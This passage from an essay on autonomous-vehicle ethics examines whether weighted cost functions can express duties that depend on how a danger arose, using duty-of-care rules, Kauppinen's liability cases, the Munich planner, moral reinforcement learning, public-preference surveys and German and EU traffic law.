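*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) also rejects choosing the crash with the lowest total harm, but without asking who is morally liable. It treats traffic law and court decisions as a social contract for driving, under which a car owes a duty of care to each road user. The car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. The paper's co-authors include J. Christian Gerdes, the Stanford engineer whose work with Thornton on cost functions was discussed earlier.

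To apply this, the software tracks a minimum acceptable distance from other people and objects, which depends on things like speed and road conditions. Anyone or anything involved in an actual or predicted breach of that distance is an "imminent hazard". The car may break a traffic rule to avoid colliding with the hazard, but only if it doesn't come too close to anyone else.

For example, suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross a double yellow line to go around them. If another vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues say that staying in the lane contains the crash by not involving anyone new.

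The approach protects third parties much as the German rule does. But its restrictions are the same whether an imminent hazard arises from another road user's mistake, a falling object or the car's own failure. D'Amato and colleagues don't discuss Kauppinen's cases, but their rules imply the answers in the following table, which assumes that everyone in the car's path would face the same risk.

| Who is in danger | Hit under equal weights | Hit under Kauppinen's account | Hit under the duty-of-care rules |
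|---|---|---|---|
| Three reckless runners or one walker | Walker | Runners | Runners |
| Three lost runners or one walker | Walker | Walker | Runners |
| One person pushed into the road or the two pushers | Person pushed | Pushers | Person pushed |
| One sunbather or one careful user | Either | User, by default | Probably the sunbather |

The duty-of-care rules give the same result as Kauppinen's view in the case of the reckless runners only because the runners are already in the truck's path. An advantage of the rules is that a car can follow them without judging anyone's conduct. People on a pavement could also rely on the car not to steer towards them to save someone else.

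The sunbather loses this protection because the car is already heading towards her. The rules allow a car to steer away from the hazard only if it can finish in a safe state, and being in a ravine isn't one. They also forbid it from deliberately causing a second collision to avoid the first, and any collision, however minor, counts as harm.

This matters most when the car created the danger. In the three-manoeuvre example, suppose the pedestrian was lawfully on a crossing when the car came round the corner too fast. D'Amato and colleagues say that a car that may be at fault should still try to avoid harm to people. But hitting the barrier would be a second collision, so their rules seem to require the car to brake, which would raise the pedestrian's risk of injury from 2 per cent to 30 per cent.

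## Can weights express a duty that depends on how the danger arose?

A fixed weight can express at least one duty owed to people one has put at risk. Kauppinen holds that, by default, the risk from an automated car should fall on its users. Suppose a designer gives each user a party weight of 0.8 and everyone outside the car a weight of 1. If the car must either drive into a ravine with its user or hit a sunbather, at equal risk of death, driving into the ravine has the lower total weighted harm.

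The weight also limits how much the duty can demand, which avoids the implausible result that four careful adults must die to spare one stranger. With two users in the car, the weighted total for the ravine rises to 1.6 times the risk, so the car hits the sunbather. With a weight of 0.4, two users would have to give way, but three would not.

But the weight stays the same when the user did nothing unusual and someone else caused the emergency. If a student races into the road without looking, a car that weights its user at 0.8 will hit a wall if that is the only way to avoid him. The weight then counts the user's slight responsibility for travelling by car against her without accounting for the student's recklessness.

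### Three runners and one walker

Kauppinen's two groups of runners show that no choice of fixed weight solves this problem. In both cases, the driver must endanger either three runners in the road or one walker on the pavement. Let p be the risk of death to anyone in the vehicle's path, and give the walker a weight of 1 and each runner a weight of w. The totals are:

- Carry on towards the runners: 3 × w × p
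- Steer towards the walker: p

The vehicle spares the walker only if w is below 1/3. Kauppinen thinks it should spare the walker when the runners were reckless, but that the driver should steer towards the walker when misleading signs sent the runners into the road, which requires w to be above 1/3. The runners are pedestrians in the road and face the same risks either way, so a fixed weight has to be the same in both cases.

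Changing the walker's weight wouldn't help, since only the ratio matters. Squaring the risks or protecting the person in most danger wouldn't help either, because any formula that uses only the risks and the type of road user has the same inputs in both cases and must give the same answer.

A designer might use location as a proxy for conduct and give anyone in the road a weight of 0.3. This protects the walker from the consequences of the students' race, but it also makes the car hit the lost runners. The result is worse when two people push a third into the road. The victim has a weight of 0.3 and the pushers have a combined weight of 2, so the car hits the victim.

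### Discounting the reckless

A history-dependent weight, which changes with how the danger arose, can handle both groups. If each reckless runner has a weight of 0.2 and each lost runner a weight of 1, three reckless runners count as 0.6 and three lost ones as 3. The car then spares the walker if the runners were reckless and spares the runners if they were lost.

However, six reckless runners count as 1.2, so the car would steer towards the walker to save them. Any weight above zero has this effect once there are enough reckless people.

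This isn't necessarily a mistake. The duty Kauppinen describes is only presumptive, and he allows that it may sometimes be permissible to harm someone who isn't liable to avert a catastrophe. If 40 students had spilled into the road after a party, many people would think their number mattered. Numbers seem to matter less when people intend to do harm. Kauppinen thinks it is permissible to kill three robbers who are trying to kill an innocent person for her wallet, if that is the only way to save her, and many people would say the same about 30 robbers. A finite discount may therefore suit cases of carelessness, while deliberate attacks call for something closer to a constraint.

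The discount also determines how much risk the car will put on the walker to spare one reckless runner, as well as how many people it takes to outweigh the walker. With a weight of 0.2, the car would put a 10 per cent risk on the walker to spare a single runner any risk above 50 per cent. A designer may accept one of these trade-offs and reject the other, but the same weight sets both.

The discount can also apply when nobody else is in danger. Kauppinen's account of liability concerns accidents in which somebody must bear a risk, but in a cost function that includes comfort and travel time, a weight of 0.2 would make the car less likely to brake for a careless pedestrian even on an empty road. One solution is to leave the runners' weight at 1 and raise the walker's to 5, which keeps the ratio between them the same without making the car more likely to put comfort ahead of the runners' safety.

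Someone who cares only about total harm could still support a discount. In a footnote, Kauppinen suggests that if people's moral code ignored responsibility for accidents, they would have less incentive to avoid creating danger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* raises a similar worry about pedestrians who step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. But a discount deters such pedestrians only if they believe the car might protect them less, and a pedestrian who hasn't heard of the policy bears the extra risk anyway.

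### The Munich discount

The Munich planner already discounts the risk to each person i according to a responsibility value, rᵢ. The preprint divides total risk by the number of people, N, to get the average, but its printed formula for the discount has no such division. Together, the two terms give person i's risk a weight of

w_B × (1/N − rᵢ)

Here w_B is the weight on average risk. In a scene with four people, anyone whose responsibility value is above 0.25 gets a negative weight. A runner with a value of 0.4 would have a weight of −0.15 × w_B. Leaving the planner's other terms aside, the car would then take a path that put that runner in more danger, even if this helped nobody.

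The formula doesn't match the surrounding text, according to which a responsibility value of 1 would remove all of a person's risk from the average. That is true only if the discount is also divided by N. The weight then becomes w_B × (1 − rᵢ) ÷ N, which can't be negative. The omission therefore looks like a slip in the printed equation, but a car programmed with the equation exactly as printed could count risk to some people as a benefit.

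The corrected discount can still cause trouble when a planner also has a term for equality. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, giving equality 0.4 times the weight of average risk kept the car from making both worse off. Now suppose Ben has a responsibility value of 0.4, and the car can choose between two manoeuvres that leave Ana with the same risk.

| Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Cost without discount | Cost with discount |
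|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With the discount, the car picks the second manoeuvre, which adds a 30 per cent risk for Ben without benefiting Ana. The preprint's claim that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit is true only for the average term by itself. For the claim to hold for both terms together, the weight on equality would have to be at most (1 − r)/2 times the weight on average risk, where r is the highest responsibility value in the scene. If r is 0.4, the limit is 0.3 times the weight on average risk.

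The planner also cannot distinguish the two groups of runners. It checks for rule violations, and both groups jumped over a barrier into traffic, so both would probably get the same value. In the pushing case, the victim is in the road and the pushers are standing where they are allowed to be, so the discount could fall on the victim.

The Munich team acknowledges the general difficulty, citing Kauppinen on the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one who is running for their life. It replies that an algorithm can use only the information it can reasonably get, and that imperfect ethical decisions are no reason to leave ethics out of the software.

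### Telling reckless from lost

Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at making these distinctions. For example, they resent a subway passenger who bumps into them through inattention but not one who loses their balance. In his runner cases, the drivers work out what has happened from the runners' appearance, the time of year or the knowledge that a marathon is taking place.

Software can look for similar evidence. *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes measuring responsibility by how much a road user takes the welfare of others into account, which it estimates by comparing what happened with what might have happened instead. Such a measure might identify an aggressive driver, but it would be less useful for the runners, because someone who wrongly believes the road is closed may move exactly like someone who doesn't care whether it is open.

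The car will often have to act on a probability. Suppose it is unsure only whether the three runners were reckless, and it gives each of them an average of two weights, 0.2 if they were reckless and 1 if they were not, weighted by the probability of each. It should then spare the walker only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the runners were reckless.

A detector that is usually right could still make many mistakes. If the runners were reckless in 900 of 1,000 such emergencies and blameless in the other 100, a car relying only on these proportions would always hit the runners, and would be wrong 100 times. With a detector that identifies each kind of runner correctly 80 per cent of the time, the car would wrongly hit blameless runners only 20 times, but it would steer towards the walker 180 times to spare reckless runners.

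The detector lowers the weighted total, because hitting three blameless people is the worst of these mistakes. But it doubles the number of cases in which the wrong party bears the risk, and most of the new mistakes endanger the walker. It may also rely on objectionable evidence. If the car learned to recognise recklessness from clothing or apparent drunkenness, it could easily give less protection to people who look young or poor.

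Kauppinen considers requiring human drivers to take control where collisions with people are likely and judgements about responsibility matter. He accepts that this would probably lead to more accidents overall, in exchange for saving some innocent people. The proposal depends on whether drivers can use their judgement in the moment before a crash. The Munich team says that drivers act mainly on instinct then. If so, their skill at judging other people might make little difference.

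He thinks it might be morally acceptable to allow automated cars on the road before they can assess responsibility as well as people do, if these cases are rare and the cars prevent enough other deaths. That seems reasonable, but it means some people will bear risks that the duty would have placed on someone else.

### A lottery that reflects responsibility

When responsibility is clear but slight, a designer might want Kauppinen's lottery, which endangers the careful user with probability 4/5 and the sunbather with probability 1/5. An ordinary weighted sum can't favour this lottery, just as it couldn't favour the coin toss between Ana and Ben. Even with a weight of 0.99 for the user, the car always chooses the ravine.

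Fixed weights can produce the lottery if the planner squares each person's risk before adding. Suppose whoever the car endangers will die, and let x be the probability that it chooses the ravine. If the user's weight is 1 and the sunbather's is 4, the car minimises

x² + 4 × (1 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 4/5, the probability that Kauppinen suggests. With four users in the car, the first term becomes 4x² and the minimum moves to 1/2. The car would then be as likely to endanger the four users as the one sunbather.

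The lottery is one way to combine a low degree of liability with some concern for numbers. But in 100 emergencies with a single user, about 20 sunbathers would die even though each car could have directed the danger towards someone at least slightly responsible for it. Someone who thinks the more liable person should always die, however small the difference in liability, would reject the lottery.

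### Can any moral view be written as a sum?

Kauppinen also suggests that sophisticated forms of consequentialism could accommodate everything he says. He cites the philosopher Douglas Portmore, who argues that any plausible moral view can be restated as an instruction to bring about the best available outcome. James Dreier had made an influential case for this idea in 1993. To restate a rule against lying, for instance, one ranks outcomes in which the agent lies below those in which the agent doesn't. If this always works, one can turn every duty into a cost function by choosing suitable numbers.

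The difficulty is what the weights have to depend on. Frances Kamm discussed a version of this case. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He regrets it, but he can stop the bomb only by killing an uninvolved woman. Many people think he must not kill her.

| How killings count | Cost of killing the sixth person | Cost of letting the bomb go off | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every killing counts once | 1 | 5 | Kill her |
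| The man's own killings count ten times | 10 | 50 | Kill her |
| Killings he commits from now on count ten times | 10 | 5 | Don't kill her |

Any extra weight on the man's own killings has to depend on when he acts, because the bomb's victims would be his victims too. The weight also has to be above 5, and a designer would know this only after deciding that the man must not kill her, so the restatement reproduces that moral judgement without helping anyone reach it.

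The man's earlier actions matter too. Suppose he can also stop the bomb by throwing himself on it. Many people would say that he must, although a passer-by could decline to make the same sacrifice. To reflect this, a cost function would have to count the passer-by's death for more than the five deaths, and the bomber's for less. Yet while having planted the bomb increases what he must sacrifice, it gives him no more right than the passer-by has to kill the sixth person.

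The same distinction applies to a driver who comes round a corner too fast and endangers someone on a crossing. The driver's speed is a reason for the driver to accept more risk of hitting the barrier, but not to swerve towards a third party. Reducing the driver's weight while leaving the third party's unchanged would represent this, but the software would first have to determine who was speeding.

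A full restatement therefore needs a weight for each person of the form

wᵢ(who acts, when they act, what happened before)

The planner can still multiply harms by weights and add the results, but the weights are no longer fixed. A designer could keep every party weight at 1 by including how the danger arose in the severity scores instead. Being hit after losing one's way would then count as a worse outcome than being hit after running out recklessly. The car would make the same choices, but the severity scale would no longer measure only injuries, and an inspector couldn't check it against medical records.

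In 2011 the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that some moral theories can't be restated as consequentialism. He defined consequentialism as ranking outcomes the same way for everyone, always leaving at least one permissible option, and giving consistent verdicts across different sets of options. The restatement of the bomb case fails the first condition, because the man's own future killings count for more in his ranking than in anyone else's. A theory that allows situations with no permissible option fails the second. Views of limited aggregation that rank options in a circle fail the third.

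Whether such a formula counts as consequentialist matters little to an engineer. Dreier and Portmore give some reason to think that a flexible enough formula could reproduce most moral views, including Kauppinen's. But this does not support fixed weights, because the flexibility comes from letting the weights change.

### Rewards and reasons

Similar limits affect reinforcement learning, which trains machines to maximise a reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine these systems in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, using ideas about how reasons combine to make an action right or wrong. In one of their examples, a person has promised to meet a friend for dinner but comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall because the child's danger is a stronger reason to stay than the promise is to leave, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner.

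Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, whereas reasons normally come in different kinds that can't always be added together.

The objection seems too strong as a claim about what such a program can do, because a designer can build the reward from several terms. It is more persuasive as a claim about what the program can explain. If harm to reckless people has a weight of 0.2 and harm to blameless people has a weight of 1, a penalty of 0.06 might represent a 30 per cent risk to someone reckless or a 6 per cent risk to someone blameless. A program that receives only the total has no record of which risk produced it, so it can't cite the recklessness to explain its choice.

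Knoks and Slavkovik find a related problem in an earlier system that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It switched between a strategy trained to score points and one trained on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. They argue that the rewards behind the second strategy mix ordinary game goals with moral penalties, so there is no principled basis for calling any of the resulting behaviour moral.

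Knoks and Slavkovik are more favourable to work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose system has a separate reward for each value and ranks those rewards in lexical priority. Separate rewards leave room for different kinds of reasons, but the fixed order makes one value more important than another in every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that most philosophers expect the relative importance of two considerations to vary, so that a promise might matter less than a child's welfare in one case and more in another.

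Kauppinen's example of the runners illustrates the same point. If the car ranks avoiding harm to bystanders above endangering fewer people, it correctly spares the walker in the case with the students but wrongly hits the lost runners. If the order is reversed, it spares the runners but wrongly hits the walker. Even with separate rewards, the car still needs information about how the danger arose.

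A master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds that kind of information into the system more directly. Its simulated robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off, and if a person is in the water, it must rescue them. When the robot can't follow both rules, it follows the one with higher priority.

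The robot learns the rules and priorities from corrections. If it walks past someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that the person's danger was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule. In the prototype, another program acts as the judge. Separate parts of the system carry out the different duties. One can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, while another learns how to perform a rescue. In initial tests, the robot could learn such rules from feedback and act on them, but the tests also revealed limitations.

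In the runners' case, a judge could teach a car that recklessly creating a danger is a reason not to shift the risk to a bystander. A correction after the marathon case could add an exception for people who reasonably thought the road was closed. The car could then give its reason in words a passenger or a court would understand. But it would still have to detect the relevant fact. A simple priority between rules also doesn't determine how many reckless people would have to be at risk to justify endangering one walker.

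A robot's reason can be clear and still be bad. Dargasz suggests that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it puts rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. People who think harming is worse than failing to help would disagree. The robot would also have a special duty to the person it pushed, because it put them in danger. A robot whose rule mentions only a person in the water will treat someone it knocked in the same as someone who slipped, unless the judge teaches it that the difference matters.

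### After the crash

Some duties begin only after the harm has happened. Knoks and Slavkovik note that when someone rightly breaks a promise to a friend to save a child, the broken promise can still explain why they feel they should apologise. A cost function keeps no record of past harms, because it calculates each new total only from future risks.

Road law assigns duties to people because they were involved in a crash. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers involved in an accident to stop as soon as they safely can. If someone is hurt, the drivers must generally notify the police and wait for them. These duties apply regardless of fault.

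A car that minimised future harm would also have some reason to stop, because calling an ambulance might save a life. But any other car nearby would have just as much reason to stop, and that reason would disappear if enough people were already helping. A driver who has hit someone is expected to stay even then, to give their name and help establish what happened.

These duties are fairly easy to program as rules, since a car can usually detect when it has hit something, but mistakes about what happened can be serious. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misidentified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then followed a rule to leave the traffic lane after a collision and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

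Someone can owe compensation even when nobody should have acted differently. In the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a crew kept a ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court agreed that this was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. By similar reasoning, if a car hit the man on the pavement to save three lost runners, he could be owed compensation even if hitting him was the right choice. The race organisers might owe part of it, because their signs sent the runners into the road.

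Including these payments in the cost function would distort the choice of whom to endanger. Courts often award more for the death or injury of someone with higher earnings, so a car programmed to reduce its expected payments would tend to steer towards poorer people.

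## Who should set the weights, and on what evidence?

If nobody else sets the weights, the company that writes the software does. Patents from Google and later Waymo describe cars that compare actions by adding up risk penalties, each equal to the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The patents leave open who decides how large each harm is. A company has a reason to favour its own customers, so writers have looked for someone with a better claim to choose, usually the public, the passenger or the legislature.

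### Asking people about sacrifice

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of people in the United States between June and November 2015. In one, 182 participants placed the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85.

Participants were less keen to own such a car. In another survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy one. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise casualties. In a third survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 for a car free of government rules about sacrifice and 21 for one subject to them.

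People want others to use cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but want to ride in cars that protect them, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a social dilemma. They worry that a law requiring self-sacrifice could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Their evidence for this is what people said about a product they couldn't yet buy, and the researchers warn that these attitudes may change. The answers are also weaker evidence about driverless taxis, whose passengers don't own the car.

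These ratings don't give party weights, because nothing about the scale determines whether a car that gives its passenger three times the weight of a pedestrian should score 85 or 40. The survey that varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100 comes closer to measuring a weight. Someone who would sacrifice the passenger for five pedestrians but not for two gives the passenger's death between 2 and 5 times the weight of a pedestrian's. But every death in these stories is certain, so the answers may not apply to small risks.

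The Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from visitors around the world, used similar stories with more characters. Visitors chose which of two groups should die when a car's brakes failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, calculating how much each feature of a group changed its chance of being spared. The number of people and their ages mattered a great deal, but being pedestrians instead of passengers raised a group's chance by only about ten percentage points.

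This method ranks the features by their influence, but it doesn't give an exchange rate. If 55 per cent of visitors always spared one pedestrian over one passenger and 45 per cent always did the opposite, the gap would be ten percentage points. That gap wouldn't show how many passengers any visitor would sacrifice to save one pedestrian.

### Asking people about risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, ask whether a car should make accidents as unlikely as possible or balance their probability against their severity. In a representative survey, 1,807 people in Germany each moved a self-driving car sideways in its lane between two other vehicles, knowing that any collision would kill everyone involved. A collision was least likely in the middle position.

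When one of the other vehicles held more people, participants on average moved away from it and towards the emptier one. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the deadliest crash less likely. They did this to about the same extent when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though it put them at more risk. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92 per cent correctly said that the middle position was the safest for the self-driving car.

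People may be more willing to accept small risks to themselves for the sake of others than certain death, which would make the social dilemma less serious in ordinary traffic. Respondents may also have found it hard to picture themselves in the car, and the survey didn't ask whether they would buy one that drove like this.

In principle, the position a participant chooses implies an exchange rate, as a car's braking threshold does. But the survey showed risk as red bars, and participants could easily move towards the vehicle with fewer people in it without working out how far.

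Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although the difference may have been due to chance. Since a crash was equally deadly for both, any extra room for the cyclist would reflect a party weight rather than a belief that cyclists get hurt more badly.

Other preferences can't be expressed as party weights. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with 1,638 participants and reported that people preferred defaults. Someone who wants a car to stay in its lane unless there is a strong reason to leave is judging the manoeuvre as well as the harm. A designer would have to represent this preference with a separate penalty or a constraint.

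### Weights for the Munich planner

The Munich planner needs weights for principles rather than people. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, used an online survey to find them. Each of the nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two strangers, and none mentioned cars. In one example, harm runs from 0 to 1, and the last three columns follow from the planner's definitions.

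| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | No risk | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The average risk is the same, so the answer depends on the other two principles. Someone who chooses B gives more weight to equality than to avoiding the greatest harm. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and after nine answers the method takes the centre of those that remain. If the answers conflict, it picks the combination that violates them least.

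Geisslinger excluded anyone who clicked through any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of 273 participants. On average, those remaining gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to average risk, 34.7 per cent to the greatest harm and 11.7 per cent to equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random.

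In the three-manoeuvre example, the planner swerved towards the third party when average risk and equality had equal weights, but with the survey's weights it hits the barrier. Equality now has only about 22 per cent of the weight of average risk, so extra danger to the safest person no longer counts as an improvement.

The weight on the greatest harm is more worrying, because that term ignores probability. Suppose a car must choose between a one-in-a-million chance of harm 1.0 to one person and a 60 per cent chance of harm 0.5 to the same person, with another person safe in both cases. With the average weights, the survey's formula gives the first option a score of about 0.35 and the second about 0.29. The car picks the lower score, so it chooses the 60 per cent chance of injury. Participants would probably be appalled. The smallest nonzero chance of injury in the example question is 20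 per cent, and a weight that gives sensible answers there can fail badly at the tiny probabilities of ordinary driving.

The participants weren't a cross-section of the public. Geisslinger advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in a journal article. Most participants were German, about 80 per cent were men, and many were in their twenties. They also disagreed widely about the weight on the greatest harm, so the average may match few of their views.

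### An ethical goal function

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, also fitted weights to people's choices. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant saw 24 pairs of outcomes and could pick either one or neither. The outcomes varied in six ways: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage.

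The model gives each feature of an outcome a number and adds these up to get the outcome's score, U. Leaving aside people who picked neither, the chance that someone picks A over B is

e^U(A) ÷ (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

Gros and colleagues chose the numbers that made the participants' choices most likely. In the severe cases, changing a serious injury to a death lowers the score by 1.15, and changing the victim from fully responsible for the danger to not responsible lowers it by 1.90. The model therefore predicts that, all else being equal, about 68 per cent of people would let a fully responsible person die to spare someone blameless a serious injury.

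That result is remarkable but fragile. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, and the researchers later dropped or merged several of them. When asked directly, only 15 per cent of participants said a car should always consider moral responsibility, and many doubted that those responsible should have to suffer worse injuries.

The numbers aren't party weights, because no feature shows whether the victim was inside the car and a weight on responsibility depends on how the danger arose. The model also applies a rule before the weights. If one outcome involves at most a minor injury and the other involves a serious injury or death, the car picks the first, whatever else is at stake. This rule is a form of lexical priority and came from a pilot study. Participants in the main experiment never chose between a minor injury and a serious one, so they could not reject it.

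A simplified version of the model predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between two outcomes, where guessing would get half right. Agreement between participants was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues regard such disagreement as normal in ethics. They plan to show people the model's decisions and the reasons for them, and to revise the model in response.

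### Preferences and what people are owed

Even an accurate survey would measure only what people prefer. Suppose nine in ten adults in a city travel by car, and most of them want passengers to count three times as much as pedestrians. Someone who doesn't travel by car can reasonably object that being outnumbered doesn't oblige her to accept more danger for their benefit. A survey could also favour cyclists over drivers. Among Gros and colleagues' participants, 36 per cent mainly cycled and 8 per cent mainly drove.

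One reply is that somebody has to choose the weights, and philosophers disagree too. McMahan and Quong, for example, hold incompatible views about the careful driver. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) follows Rawls and describes a trade-off as a political problem when reasonable people disagree about it. The task is then to treat people with different views fairly, which doesn't require finding out who is right. Public input doesn't prove that the chosen weight is correct, but it can give people who disagree with it a reason to accept it.

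The reply is persuasive when several answers are defensible, such as how many extra injuries to accept for a more even spread of risk. It is less persuasive when someone claims a right that a majority has no authority to remove, such as a bystander's claim not to be sacrificed. The public could choose weights within limits that protect such rights, but people would still have to settle those limits by argument. A few hundred volunteers answering an online survey haven't authorised anything, though their answers could at most help a legislature decide what to ask.

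### Letting the passenger choose

Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that lets the passenger choose a setting from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Their argument for it is partly legal. In many countries, a driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. It is doubtful whether the same defence would cover software that makes the same choice, because the programmer isn't in danger. With the knob, the passenger, whose own life is at stake, makes the decision instead.

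The defence would protect passengers only from criminal punishment. They might still have to pay compensation, and insurers might charge more for an egoistic setting. When the passenger isn't in danger, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

The same arithmetic works for groups if each side's figure is multiplied by the number of people on that side. In the earlier example, a setting of 0.6 gave 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight. With four passengers and two people outside, the figures become 1.2 and 0.72, so the car goes straight instead of swerving. Equal weights would give the same answer, because swerving would kill two people on average and going straight 1.8.

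One objection to letting passengers set the weights is that they would be choosing how much danger other people bear. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) raises this objection to very egoistic settings and proposes that users instead choose among six ethical theories, within legal limits. But a user who picks "egoism" or "altruism" from a menu may have even less idea of the relative weight on their own safety and other people's than one who sets a dial to 0.6.

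Letting passengers choose the setting also creates a collective problem, which Thoma credits to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Suppose the egoistic setting lowers a passenger's annual risk of death by one in a million but raises the risk to others by a total of three in a million. Every passenger gains by choosing it, whatever the others do. If everyone chooses it and the extra risk is spread evenly, each person's annual risk rises by a net two in a million. Even self-interested passengers would then have a reason to support one compulsory setting. Someone who never rides in a car would bear the added risk and gain nothing.

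Defenders of the dial often say that a compulsory setting is paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs. The choice does seem to belong to a passenger who wants to take on more risk to spare others, but not to one who wants to move risk onto a stranger. A dial that ran only from impartial to altruistic would therefore avoid Thoma's objection when the passenger is riding alone. If a child were also in the car, even the altruistic setting would impose a risk on someone who hadn't chosen it.

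### One journey or a whole fleet

How a car should treat risk also depends on whether it acts for its passenger or for the people who control the fleet. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. In one of her examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up behind in the next lane. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

| Choice | Chance of a fatal crash | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths, one case | Expected deaths, 100,000 cases |
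|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% | 1 | 0.003 | 300 |
| Change lanes | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 | 200 |

Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, even though changing lanes has the lower expected harm, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A little extra caution about the worst outcome seems reasonable for one driver on one journey.

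A manufacturer decides all 100,000 cases at once. If the cases are independent, staying in the lane has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing fewer than 250 deaths, while changing lanes has about a 0.7 per cent chance of causing more than 250. Changing lanes is almost certain to save lives overall, so the driver's caution looks hard to defend for a manufacturer.

Thoma's argument supports multiplying harm by its probability, as a weighted sum does, when the decision-maker controls a fleet. It weakens Goodall's proposal that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. But it doesn't show that every party should have a weight of 1. A fleet that counts passengers double would also do reliably better over many cases, measured by its own weighted number of deaths.

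The assumption of independence also matters because every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a mistaken estimate is repeated across the fleet. If the true chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, about 400 people would die, and the large number of cases would make that result more certain. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to be cautious about errors in its own forecasts, even if it has no reason to be cautious about ordinary bad luck.

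The proxy problem also affects the surveys. Thoma notes that researchers who collect judgements about single dilemmas and then program cars to match them treat each car as a stand-in for an individual driver. Participants might answer differently if the question gave the totals for a fleet. The Munich survey addressed this to a small extent by letting participants view each person as a group of ten, with two of the ten injured when the risk was 20 per cent.

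Thoma argues that if cars act for their users, the fleet will almost certainly kill more people than necessary. If the cars act for manufacturers or regulators, those bodies will control decisions that individuals used to make, and passengers may have to live with the results of choices they would never have made. She also thinks it unfair to hold designers responsible for the fleet's total deaths if they had to program the cars to reflect drivers' attitudes to risk.

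### What the law allows

Legislators can consider whole fleets and protect people whom survey respondents would outvote. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must account for their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weight people further by personal characteristics.

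The Act therefore forbids a car from counting a child's death more than an adult's in an emergency. It doesn't specify whether being a passenger is a personal characteristic. In ordinary language it is a role, so the wording doesn't clearly rule out giving passengers a higher weight. The Act also doesn't set numerical weights for harm to different people. Germany's ethics commission had gone further in 2017 by prohibiting the sacrifice of uninvolved people, but its rules were recommendations.

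The European Union's 2022 rules are stricter because they also forbid putting passengers first. Both the German and the European bans on using personal characteristics apply when danger to life is unavoidable. They give little guidance on how much room a car should leave a cyclist on an ordinary journey, where weights may affect far more people.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission addressed ordinary driving. Its fifth recommendation is that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, which could justify leaving extra room or giving pedestrians and cyclists a weight above 1. In the sixth, the group accepts that it may be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. The group would judge that behaviour by whether it results from a continuous distribution of risk intended to increase safety and promote equality between categories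 of road users. This would allow fixed weights if they produce acceptable results across traffic as a whole.

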